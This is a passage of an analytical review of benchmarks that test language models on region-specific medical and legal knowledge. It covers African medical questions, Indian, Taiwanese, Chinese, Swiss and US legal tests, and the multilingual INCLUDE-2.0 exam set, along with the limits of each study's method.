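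These gaps are weak evidence that the models lack local knowledge. Eight of the 29 models did better on the African questions than on the American ones, and the two sets also differ in difficulty. GPT-4o scored 87% on the Kenyan questions, almost as high as on the American ones, but 73% on the Nigerian and 70% on the South African. The South African set had only 54 questions, all in paediatrics, a subject in which the models did relatively badly everywhere. Many exam questions also don't depend on the region. In one printed example, the examinee must diagnose a woman with HIV, wasted muscles and a raised muscle enzyme, and the answer would be the same in the United States.

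The scores are now mainly of historical interest. *AfriMed-QA* (Asiedu, 2025), an update from Google, charts results only up to May 2025 and reports that Google trained MedGemma partly on the questions. A high score from MedGemma would therefore no longer show that it can handle unfamiliar African questions. The same may be true of other new models, since the questions are public.

### Few local clinicians took the same tests

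AfriMed-QA had clinicians rate answers without knowing whether they came from a model or from the clinicians and medical trainees who had contributed questions. On multiple-choice questions that the raters thought required African expertise, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for correctness and the human answers averaged 4.59. Raters saw some possibility of harm in 3 of GPT-4o's 370 answers and in 17 of the 314 human answers. The local contributors did worse than GPT-4o even on the questions that should have suited them best, although exam questions leave out much of what a local clinician knows.

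Neither of the two studies of conflicting guidelines compares AI models with local experts. Bergamaschi and colleagues recruited nine primary care physicians with a median of 11 years' experience after residency, but gave them only US cases, so no physicians answered the international ones. The physicians' plans fully followed the guidance in 50.5% of cases, and in 70.0% after they had seen a Gemini model's recommendation. More than half of the cases fell outside ordinary primary care.

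No clinician answered the 30 neuroradiology vignettes either. A French neuroradiologist would know that the patient is in France, which is a large advantage over the models. But the same specialist might do no better than o3 at applying a Canadian rule from memory. Doctors also don't always follow their own country's guidelines. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite an audit of CT referrals in seven European countries, where adherence ranged from 58% to 86%. The audit covered ordinary referrals, not cases chosen because guidelines conflict, but it suggests that local doctors would not have scored 30 out of 30.

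## National law: examinations and legal research

Human results are easier to find in law than in medicine, where few clinicians have taken the tests that researchers give to models. Many countries require lawyers to pass an official exam, and they release the questions, the answer keys and sometimes the marks. These exams also set a professional standard, so researchers can check whether a model meets it.

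The strongest models pass several of these exams. They do worse on long written answers and on citing the right authority. It is hard to tell how much of this weakness comes from unfamiliar national law.

### Indian exams, from law school to the Supreme Court

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 6,218 multiple-choice questions from four Indian exams, two that select students for law degrees and two that select judges in Delhi. Each wrong answer lost a quarter of a mark, as in the real exams, and the models had no web search or other tools. The table compares three of the models with the top human scorers, averaged over several years.

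| Exam | Top human scorers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Chat | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school admission, undergraduate | 148.9 | 156.6 | 134.7 | 143.5 |
| Law school admission, postgraduate | 88.6 | 102.8 | 100.8 | 88.5 |
| Delhi Judicial Service | 162.7 | 182.5 | 162.7 | 150.7 |
| Delhi Higher Judicial Service | 114.1 | 139.4 | 119.4 | 112.8 |

The human figures for the two Delhi exams are doubtful. According to an appendix to the paper, the top marks for these exams have not been released. Both figures are also identical to a model's average (GPT-5 Chat's for one exam and DeepSeek Chat v3's for the other), so a copying error is possible.

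The postgraduate exam is the best comparison, because the undergraduate exam also tests English, current affairs and arithmetic. The postgraduate exam covers Indian constitutional, family, tax and labour law, among other subjects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average top scorer by 14 marks out of 120. Some of these questions may have been in its training data, since they are public, but the model can evidently answer questions on a good deal of textbook Indian law.

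The written exam was harder for the models. Only an Advocate-on-Record may file a case in India's Supreme Court. To become one, a lawyer needs four years' practice, a year's training under an existing Advocate-on-Record and a pass in an exam that the court sets. Five Advocates-on-Record graded answers to the 2023 exam from three models and from that year's top scorer. These are the average marks out of 100, rounded:

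| Paper | Top scorer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and procedure | 82 | 68 | 60 | 41 |
| Advocacy and ethics | 72 | 72 | 64 | 59 |
| Leading cases | 74 | 62 | 46 | 51 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the top scorer on ethics but lost by 13 marks on procedure and 12 on leading cases. Four of the five graders put Gemini 12 to 18 marks behind on leading cases, and the fifth gave the two scripts equal marks, yet Juvekar and colleagues describe the result as a statistical tie.

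The comparison is with the year's best candidate. Gemini's score of 203 out of 300 could be higher than the scores of many lawyers who passed, but the study includes no scripts from ordinary candidates.

The blinding was also weak. Each grader received three pairs of scripts, one for each model, and the same human script appeared in all three. Graders almost certainly noticed the repetition, and some wrote comments suggesting that they suspected AI. Their marks for the human script also varied widely, from 69 to 98 on the procedure paper.

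### What the Indian lawyers marked down

The graders' main complaint was about how the answers used legal authority. One answer discussed curative petitions, which are a last request to the Supreme Court to correct its own final judgment, but left out *Rupa Ashok Hurra v. Ashok Hurra*, the controlling precedent. Other answers cited a famous case without explaining its relevance to the question.

Graders also objected to padding, which they called "slop". The models paraphrased principles that the question already assumed, explored side issues and added disclaimers. They wrote long, general paragraphs where examiners expected concise points, and some answers opened with phrases like "As an aspiring Advocate on Record".

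The prompts probably caused some of the padding. They instructed the models to "be verbose" while keeping the marks for each question in mind, and the prompt for the procedure paper also called for comprehensive answers. A missing precedent is more serious, because an instruction to write at length doesn't explain the omission.

The exam has a fourth paper, on drafting court documents, which the researchers excluded from the scores after a trial run. An Advocate-on-Record judged one draft by Gemini 2.5 Pro "not evaluable". The heading that names the parties was missing or malformed, the affidavit and signature blocks were missing or misplaced, and the draft cited the wrong court rules and misstated a court fee.

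A template would fix the layout, but the wrong rules and the wrong fee reflect a lack of local knowledge. A lawyer who files in that court every week would be unlikely to make those mistakes. One draft is weak evidence, but the models would probably have done worst on the paper that was left out.

### Passing the bar in Taiwan

*TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) used Taiwan's official exam papers, marking guides and criminal judgments to test 13 models. On 16,493 multiple-choice questions from exams for 18 professional fields, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 81% correctly, GPT-5 77% and GPT-5.2 74%. The researchers estimate that a human candidate needs roughly 70–80% to pass, but this is only a rough guide because the official cut-offs combine law with other subjects.

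The 117 essay questions come from the exam for lawyers, judges and prosecutors. To qualify as a lawyer, a candidate needs about 350 of the 900 marks for the legal subjects and a place in the top third. Five models reached this threshold, and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B did best. No model reached the threshold for judges and prosecutors, and the top 3% of candidates scored over 100 marks more than Qwen3-235B. The higher threshold has more to do with competition for few posts than with the test itself, since future judges and lawyers answer the same questions, with different weights for each subject.

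The pass mark is below 40%, so an answer can pass despite large gaps. The official marking guides list 580 points across all the essays. GPT-5 got 166 of them fully right, 187 partly right and 42 wrong, and it left out the other 185, almost a third of the total. In a real case, a client might lose because of one such omission.

The comparison with human candidates is also approximate. Official examiners marked the candidates' answers, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the models' answers, including their own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot show whether a model would beat law graduates if human examiners marked its answers.

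The third task gave each model the facts of 535 criminal cases and asked for the relevant statutory provisions and the court's decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within three months of the actual prison term in half of the cases where its answer on the term was scored. But only 5.7% of its statute citations were correct, while 24.1% were to provisions that do not exist and 70.2% were to real provisions that did not apply.

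The scoring may partly explain why these citation figures are so low. The researchers extracted citations down to the paragraph and sub-paragraph, so a model that named the right article but the wrong paragraph may have received no credit. A small model trained on Taiwanese text had the best result, 9.9%, which the researchers attributed to memorised judgments.

### An inheritance question that every model missed

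One question from the Taiwanese exams shows how local law can lead a model to the wrong answer even when the arithmetic is easy. A widowed parent gave one child 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million to open a shop. The parent then died, leaving 3 million in cash. How much does the child who studied abroad inherit?

Under article 1173 of Taiwan's Civil Code, only the money for the shop counts as an advance on the inheritance, not the money for studying. The estate is therefore 4.5 million. Each child is due 2.25 million, and the one who studied abroad receives all of it in cash. All 13 models got the question wrong, and 11 of them answered 1.5 million. A model gets that figure if it ignores both gifts and splits the cash equally, or if it treats both gifts as advances, because each child is then due 3 million from a total of 6 million and has already received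 half.

Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to the calculations involved, but the models more likely missed the rule about which gifts count, since they can divide 4.5 by two.

The 290 questions that no model answered correctly involve 149 statutes, including the one that sets out the organisation of the National Palace Museum. The facts they test are close to the region-embedded kind, which is recorded mainly in local sources. These questions made up under 2% of the exam questions, so a model can get all of them wrong and still score highly.

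Language does not seem to be the main problem. When the researchers translated the 2024 questions into English and Simplified Chinese, GPT-4o's average accuracy stayed about the same. In English it improved on some statutes, such as one on officials' property declarations that draws heavily on American law. It did worse in areas that depend on Taiwan's numerical thresholds, such as tax.

### Advising a client in China

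The writer of an exam question has already selected the facts and decided what the legal question is. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares exam questions with legal consultation. Of its 649 questions about Chinese law, 473 are based mostly on real requests for advice and 176 are in the style of the national judicial exam. For each question, legal experts wrote a checklist that adds points for good advice and deducts them for harmful mistakes. A Qwen model graded the answers and agreed with human experts on 79% of the individual checklist items.

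Eighteen models took the test. The table shows eight of them, with scores as a percentage of the available points.

| Model | Type | Consultation | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | General | 72.8 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | General | 73.2 | 80.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 70.1 | 66.7 |
| LegalOne-8B | Legal | 62.9 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 57.2 | 54.3 |
| Farui-Plus | Legal | 15.6 | 24.0 |
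| LawLLM-7B | Legal | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| SaulLM-54B | Legal | 9.1 | 8.7 |

Four of the five models built for law came last. Most of them are older than the general models, and the two Saul models were developed mainly for law outside China, so this doesn't show that legal training is useless. LegalOne-8B, a small but recent legal model, beat GPT-5.2 and several others. Its developers include the benchmark's lead authors, so an independent test would be useful.

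Two of the printed questions illustrate the difference between an exam and a consultation. In the exam question, a courier leaves a parcel at the wrong door. The recipient opens it by mistake and later refuses to return the contents, a flying disc worth 2,000 yuan. This isn't fraud, because the recipient deceived nobody to get the disc. The question includes all the necessary facts, so the candidate only has to apply the definition of a crime to them.

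In the consultation, an admirer repeatedly sent the user money and is now suing to get it back, claiming it was a loan. The user wants to know the admirer's chances and how to respond. A good answer has to predict what a court might do, pick out the facts that help the user (such as the lack of a written promise to repay) and suggest a defence. It loses points if it accepts that the money was a loan, or if it advises the user to admit this in return for paying by instalments. This user is also telling only one side of the story and may not know which details matter.

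The experts' general standards for consultation include noticing an urgent deadline, asking for missing facts, using language a layperson can understand and being honest about uncertainty. Exams seldom reward these skills. LexRubric tests them only partly because the model can ask a question but never receives a reply.

Unlike an exam, a consultation also requires the model to work out which country's law applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that a chatbot's guess about the user's jurisdiction depends on the language of the question, and can be wrong even when the rest of the answer is fluent and plausible.

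Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that consultation is harder partly because users' accounts are longer, but by their own figures the exam questions are longer on average. Another possible explanation is that consultation checklists average 22 points, compared with 10 for exams, so an answer of the same quality could leave more points uncovered.

All 14 Chinese-made models scored higher on the exam questions than on consultation, while all four foreign models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, scored higher on consultation. One likely reason is that the exam questions depend more on detailed knowledge of Chinese law, which the Chinese models probably saw more of in training. GPT-5.2 was 7 points behind Kimi K2.6 on clarity and structure, but 31 points behind on legal accuracy. Some of the 31-point gap may be because GPT-5.2 tends to omit article numbers, which many of the checklists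 require.

Legal experts wrote a reference answer to every LexRubric question, but the researchers report no scores for those answers. The results therefore show which models give better advice by the experts' standards, but not whether any of them would lose to a Chinese lawyer.

### American lawyers and ChatGPT

In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published its *VLAIR* report on legal research, in which AI products beat practising lawyers. The study used 200 questions about US federal and state law, most of them typical of private practice. Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers.

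Lawyers with legal research experience at one US firm wrote the human answers. Vals AI does not say how many lawyers there were or how long they had practised. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI. ChatGPT could search the web, and three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) could use their own sources.

Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers blind. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. The lawyers who answered the questions scored 69% overall, and the four products scored 74–78%. On accuracy alone, Legal Tech Monitor reports 71% for the lawyers and 80% for ChatGPT.

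The lawyers may have lost marks for brevity, as the Kenyan doctors probably did. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over non-profit organisations, the lawyers relied on a definition in the statute and one court ruling and scored 18%, while the products explained the exceptions and scored 80–100%. Overall, though, the lawyers had fewer scores of zero, the mark for an answer that is substantively wrong or missing.

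The lawyers did better when a question depended on industry usage. A user asked about remedies in California "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers understood that this meant selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because they treated it as a real estate question or missed the right provision. The reference to California didn't show which field was meant, since both have sponsors and brokers there.

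The questions also included instructions on where to look, such as "Search California primary law", which removed one source of local error. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall.

Vals AI has a commercial relationship with at least one of the companies it tested, and any company could withdraw its product before publication. According to Legal Tech Monitor, vLex withdrew, and Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never took part. The results therefore cover only companies that were willing to have their scores published.

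The Indian and American studies don't show that models can beat lawyers on American law but not on Indian law, because the studies differed in more than the country's law. The Indian study compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no access to sources, to the year's best candidate on an exam that required long arguments. The American study compared ChatGPT, which had web access, to lawyers doing an ordinary task, and most of its questions needed a specific answer with a citation. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

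### Why scores from different legal systems are hard to compare

GPT-5 answered 77% of the Taiwanese multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 63% of those in *LEXAM* (2025), a test built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. The format of a question can affect scores more than the country does, so this gap doesn't mean that GPT-5 knows Taiwanese law better than Swiss law.

LEXam showed this by changing the number of answer choices while keeping the law and the statements to be assessed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with four choices and 36% with 32.

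In LEXam, models did worse on Swiss law than on international law or general legal topics, which looks like a weakness in local law. They also did worse in German than in English. If most of the Swiss law questions are in German, the law and the language could each explain part of the gap. The Swiss questions also cover different subjects, so they might be harder even for Swiss students, but LEXam includes no student answers to check this against.

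Giving models the same task in every country does not solve the problem. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) tested nine models on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The tasks included identifying the type of court or decision, and the correct answers came from the official registries.

The answer often appeared in the document itself. A keyword search identified the type of Dutch decision 96% of the time. When Ovcharov hid the telltale words, Qwen3 32B's accuracy on this task fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, barely better than guessing between the two options. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, was almost unaffected. A high score on the Dutch decisions could therefore reflect legal understanding in one model and word-matching in another.

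Tasks with the same name can also differ. In France, the models had to predict the outcome of a case from its facts, but 93% of the decisions came from the Cour de cassation, which reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not retry the facts. The level of the court changed accuracy by up to 14 points in some tasks, even among decisions with the same correct answer. If one country's sample contains more appeals than another's, the two countries' scores will differ for reasons unrelated to how well a model knows their law.

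In an earlier version of the benchmark, the scoring program marked Czech answers wrong if they included the correct accents, which lowered some models' accuracy on one task by up to 90 points. A reader could easily have mistaken the low scores for ignorance of Czech law.

### The same problem in different places

A study has to keep the problem the same and change only the place to separate the effect of local law from general legal difficulty. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Place Matters*. They took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit, removed any sign of location, and asked three models from late 2024 about each one as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. A typical problem was how long a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit. The models had to cite a law and summarise it, and two qualified lawyers checked the summary against the law's actual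 text.

| Place | Any error (%) | Major error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45 | 24 |
| London | 55 | 37 |
| Sydney | 61 | 46 |

All the questions were in English, so language cannot explain the gap. Curran and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on more text about the law of larger jurisdictions. California has about 39 million people, and New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, has about 8 million.

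The results by subject support this explanation. In employment, where Australia's main statute is federal, the models had similar error rates for Sydney (41%) and Los Angeles (43%). In housing, where state law applies, the rates were 79% for Sydney and 55% for Los Angeles. The models cited the New South Wales Residential Tenancies Act 32 times and never got it entirely right.

The way a place organises its laws could also matter. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, where the rules on family matters are spread over several statutes. That makes the right section harder to find, and some of the minor errors were only a wrong sub-section. But Sydney, with 62 laws, had more errors than London, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

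A model's performance can differ between places even when it has the text of the law. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) asked models labour-law questions and let them retrieve passages from each US state's code. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and missed rules, ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. Arkansas is a much smaller state, so the amount of training data is probably not the main reason for the difference.

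Some apparent errors may also come from the question. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) warns that systems can give contradictory answers from the same statute if nobody specifies, for instance, whether to count old provisions still printed in the code. It adds that many states put their rules in regulations or official guidance, which a search of the statutes would miss.

*Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) makes an even more closely controlled comparison, using recent models. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has different income limits in each state. In October 2026, Feng reported asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three of these limits in every state and the District of Columbia, changing only the name of the place. Both models answered from memory, with little or no reasoning.

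The models gave the correct limits for pregnant women and infants 48–68% of the time, but for parents only 21–28% of the time. Some wrong answers were figures from other states. Claude, for example, gave 218% of the federal poverty level for one of Indiana's limits. Kentucky uses that figure, but Indiana had not used it in any year that Feng checked.

Other mistakes matched another state's figure but may have had a different cause. Claude's answer of 41% for parents in Oklahoma matches Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's own limit in 2018, so Claude may have given an outdated figure. Out of 153 questions each, Claude gave 37 wrong answers that matched another state's figure and GPT gave 47. Feng then excluded answers that could be the right state's figure from an earlier year or under a different reporting convention, which left 10 for Claude and 25 for GPT.

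This is good evidence that naming the jurisdiction does not always stop a model from using another jurisdiction's rule. But it concerns only three numbers in one programme, and a chatbot with web search could look them up. Feng also mentions CrossLex, a 2026 benchmark that tests more of a lawyer's work by keeping the facts of a case the same across three legal systems.

Neither Feng nor Curran and colleagues asked local professionals the same questions. A benefits adviser in Indianapolis probably wouldn't quote Kentucky's limit, but might well quote Indiana's limit from the year before.

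## INCLUDE-2.0: exam questions from 86 countries

INCLUDE-2.0, which Romanou and colleagues released in November 2026, is much broader than Feng's Medicaid test. It has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, in 91 languages. Each country's questions come from its own exams, which differ in subject and difficulty, so the scores can't show which countries a model knows best. The test is more useful for finding out which kinds of local knowledge models lack, and whether their errors come from gaps in knowledge or difficulty with the language.

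### From exam paper to labelled question

Native speakers and regional associations supplied school and university exams, professional certification tests and licence exams, such as those for drivers. About 78% of the questions came from new, unpublished material, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Language and linguistics is the largest subject, with 28,000 questions. Law has about 15,000 and medical sciences about 13,300.

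OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated every question into English and sorted it into one of the four kinds: region-agnostic (same answer everywhere), region-conditional (answer varies by country), region-anchored (widely documented fact about a place) and region-embedded (fact recorded mainly in local sources). Nobody checked all the translations. Two AI specialists independently sorted a sample of 100 questions, and GPT-5.5's choices matched each specialist's about 80% of the time on average. The specialists agreed with each other on 76%, so people also have trouble telling the kinds apart.

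### Local sources make the difference

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when four commercial models received the questions in the original language. Each language counts equally in the averages, so the 152 questions in Esan, a Nigerian language, weigh as much as the 24,102 in Persian.

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
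| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 |

All four models did better on region-anchored questions than on region-agnostic ones, which include a lot of mathematics and science, so a question isn't hard for them just because it concerns a particular place. But their scores averaged 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored lower overall but had almost the same drop, 14.4 points.

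The region-conditional column matters most for legal and medical advice. The first three models scored only one to three and a half points lower there than on region-agnostic questions. This is a fairly good result, although the conditions were favourable because the prompt named the country and the correct answer was always one of four options.

The 14.5-point drop partly reflects how region-embedded facts were defined. GPT-5.5 labelled a fact region-embedded if it rated the fact as seldom recorded in English-language and international sources, and models trained mostly on such sources are likely to do badly on those facts. GPT-5.5 may also have been more likely to rate a fact as seldom recorded if it couldn't answer the question. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and suggest checking the labels against an independent measure of how widely available each fact is.

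### Four outcomes for each question

Every question exists in two languages. The next table shows how often Claude Opus 4.7 got both versions right, only one right, or both wrong on region-specific questions, meaning all kinds except region-agnostic. The paper reports the model's accuracy in each language and how often it was right in that language only. The both-right and both-wrong figures can be calculated from these.

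| | Right in the original language (%) | Wrong in the original language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 61.3 | 6.6 |
| Wrong in English | 11.6 | 20.5 |

If Claude answers a question correctly only in English, it can evidently produce the fact but has trouble with the original language. If it is right only in the original language, the fact may be easier to retrieve in the language it was learned in, or the translation may be faulty. If it is wrong in both, the most likely explanation is that it lacks the knowledge.

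On region-specific questions, 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English, by up to 11 points, while all four commercial frontier models did better in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Translating a question into English may therefore help an open-weight model but is likely to hurt a frontier model.

Romanou and colleagues use a formula to separate general difficulty with a language from trouble reaching regional facts in it:

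D_spec = P(wrong in the original language | right in English), for region-specific questions

D_agn = the same probability, for region-agnostic questions

Δ = D_spec − D_agn

For Claude Opus 4.7, D_spec is 14.3% and D_agn is 13.3%. Of every 100 region-specific questions it gets right in English, it misses about 14 in the original language. For questions with no regional content, it misses about 13, so general language difficulty accounts for almost all of the loss. (These percentages are averages of per-language values, so D_spec is higher than the 6.6 and 61.3 in the table would suggest.) Δ is 0.9 points after rounding. It ranges from −1.5 to 0.9 for the commercial models and reaches 5.8 for the open-weight Qwen 3-32B.

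Lucky guesses can produce a positive Δ even in a model that has no trouble with the language. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 region-agnostic questions and 60 of 100 region-specific ones without guessing, in either language, and guesses on the rest.

| | Region-agnostic | Region-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Known in both languages | 80 | 60 |
| Guessed correctly in English | 5 | 10 |
| Of those, guessed wrongly in the original language | 3.75 | 7.5 |
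| Share of correct English answers lost | 3.75 / 85 = 4.4% | 7.5 / 70 = 10.7% |

Δ is then 6.3 points, more than for any model in the study. A real model's guesses would often match in the two languages, which would make the effect smaller, but a Δ of a few points is still weak evidence of a problem with regional facts.

### Questions that almost every model misses

Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models as a group do no better than chance on it, in both the original language and English. With four options, chance is 25%. They count only region-anchored and region-embedded questions, because a wrong answer to a region-conditional question could be the rule in another country.

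Overall, 13.6% of these questions are knowledge-dark. Among countries with thousands of questions, the share is highest in Ghana (34.2% of 5,708) and Nigeria (30.0% of 8,406), followed by Ethiopia (25.3% of 2,013). In Kenya it is 15.2%. Qatar's share is higher than Ghana's, at 37.5%, but it is based on only 259 questions.

Although a third of the Ghanaian questions are dark, the best models may answer some of them correctly. Most of the 23 models are open-weight and have 3 to 70 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have. A question that all four commercial models got right and the other 19 got wrong would still count as dark, because only 17% of the models had answered it correctly.

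The models also score significantly below chance on about half of the dark questions in Ghana and Nigeria. A model guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time. To do worse, the models must tend to choose the same wrong option, perhaps because it is better known internationally. A mistake in the answer key could also produce scores below chance.

The high shares are also weak evidence of how well models would advise a Ghanaian or Nigerian professional. English is the official language of both countries, but the test has no exams in English. It uses exams in six of Ghana's languages and 13 of Nigeria's, and over four-fifths of the questions are region-anchored or region-embedded. Many probably test language and culture rather than, say, the rules for prescribing a drug.

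*NaijaFacts* (2026) provides some independent evidence on Nigeria. It tested eight models on questions about Nigerian facts in Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, with answers first in the same language and then in English. Switching to English answers changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.9 points, which shows that writing the answer wasn't the obstacle. *NaijaFacts* concludes that the models didn't know the facts, but some models may not have understood the questions, which stayed in the Nigerian languages.

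A model can also contain a fact that it fails to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could supply a fact when given the passage leading up to it. Then they asked about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions (which club hosted the band's first concert, and which band first played at that club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts with the passage. Without it, the models failed to answer all the questions about 26–34% of the facts, or 11–12% if they could reason at length first.

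Some of INCLUDE-2.0's dark questions may therefore concern facts that the models store but struggle to recall, especially since the researchers set the GPT models to low reasoning. Others probably concern facts the models lack. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, but a Ghanaian school syllabus may barely appear online.

### Why rare facts are hard for a model

In 2022, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models were more accurate on questions with more such documents, and the relationship was partly causal. "Long-tail" describes data in which a few facts appear very often and a huge number appear only a handful of times.

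Badhe and colleagues describe obstacles at other stages besides the weak learning of rare facts in training. Models process text in pieces. A common English word is usually one piece, while a word such as "fontomfrom", a Ghanaian drum, may be split into several pieces that mean nothing by themselves. Models also represent more concepts than they have separate dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and frequent concepts interfere with rare ones more than the reverse.

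Later training, which makes a model helpful and safe, can add to the problem. Its examples and ratings mostly concern common topics, and the model may learn to give generic answers to obscure questions or decline to answer them.

Even a fact that survives all this may not reach the user. Suppose a model gives a probability of 70% to one wrong answer, 27% to another and 3% to the correct one. Many systems choose at random among only the most likely continuations, for example those that together make up at least 95% of the probability. The two wrong answers make up 97%, so such a system would never give the correct one. A multiple-choice exam lists the correct answer, so INCLUDE-2.0 may make models look better on rare facts than they would in a conversation.

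Retrieval supplies a model with relevant documents, so the model depends less on how often a fact appeared in training. But search tools can also favour well-documented subjects, and retrieval can't find a fact that isn't in the collection.

These explanations are mostly based on older or smaller models. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that frontier models now store many rare facts but recall them less reliably than common ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from Wikipedia's least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from its most-visited pages. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63% from the least-visited pages and 85% from the most-visited ones.

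### Does translation hide the country?

The next table shows how many points each model's score changed when the questions were in English instead of the original language.

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −5.6 | −8.0 | −4.7 | −11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −2.7 | −4.6 | −3.6 | −9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −1.0 | −8.2 | −1.1 | −6.2 |
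| GPT-5.4-mini | +1.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 | −6.8 |

Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.2 points on region-conditional questions but only 1.0 on region-agnostic ones. An obvious explanation is that a question in Polish suggests that Polish law applies, and translation removes that clue, so Claude might give the American rule instead.

But the clue doesn't disappear entirely, because the instructions for both versions name the country each question comes from. A translated Polish question still comes with the word "Poland", so Claude never had to guess the country from the language alone.

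The prompt's language might still act as a second clue to which country is meant. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* gave seven models 60 short topics, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When the models had to give a single answer, they assumed American rules in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese prompts. If English has this strong an effect, a model might sometimes apply American rules even when an English question names Poland.

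*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers asked 32 models questions such as when the tax year ends, in 12 languages and without naming a country. In languages other than English, 50% of responses gave the American answer. The expected figure was 26%, since other countries sometimes have the same answer. The researchers then named the country. Among models that got more than 70% of these questions right, American answers made up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes.

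The other columns of the table only partly support this explanation. Claude lost just 1.1 points on region-anchored questions, which is consistent with it, because a question about a famous event usually identifies the place. But Claude lost 6.2 points on region-embedded questions, many of which should also make the place clear. Something other than the country clue probably caused that loss, and it could also have lowered the region-conditional score.

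One possible explanation is that a model recalls a rule it learned from Polish text more easily when the question uses the Polish legal term. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that much of what a model learns in one language is unavailable to it in another, and that most of this gap remained when model size increased from 360 million to 7 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, so the gap may be smaller for them.

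Translation errors are another candidate, and legal questions are especially prone to them. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives two examples from an American law test. The Romanian version turned the "estates" of two dead people, which can sue a company, into their wealth, which can't. The Danish version changed a 200-acre plot to 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. INCLUDE-2.0 translates into English instead, but a Polish legal term with no English equivalent could cause similar errors. A question about a language's grammar may be impossible to translate.

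The translations may also suit some models better than others. GPT-5.5 wrote them, and the two OpenAI models lost less than Gemini on every kind of question. Romanou and colleagues add that the wording of the instructions and how a model splits text into pieces could affect the results.

Claude's result on region-conditional questions is also unusual, because it lost 7.2 points more on them than on region-agnostic questions, while the other three models lost 1.5 to 2.4 points more. On region-embedded questions, all four lost 5 to 8 points more than on region-agnostic ones. The more dependable finding is therefore that frontier models do worse in English on facts recorded mainly in local sources.

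Separating the effect of the country's name from that of the language would take two more versions of each question, one in each language, that leave out the name. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) uses part of such a design, comparing English questions that state the cultural setting with local-language questions that don't. If Claude's loss in English grew sharply without the country's name, the name must have been helping it a lot. It would also help to know which wrong options the models chose, and how many of those options were correct in the United States.

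### The best model depends on the language

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score in the original languages, but another model beat it in 36 of the 91 languages. Only eight of these differences were statistically significant, so the other 28 may be due to chance. In Kannada, spoken in southern India, GPT-5.5 won by one question out of 541. In Oromo, spoken in Ethiopia, the small model Gemma 3-4B beat Gemini 27% to 23%, but both scores are about what guessing would produce.

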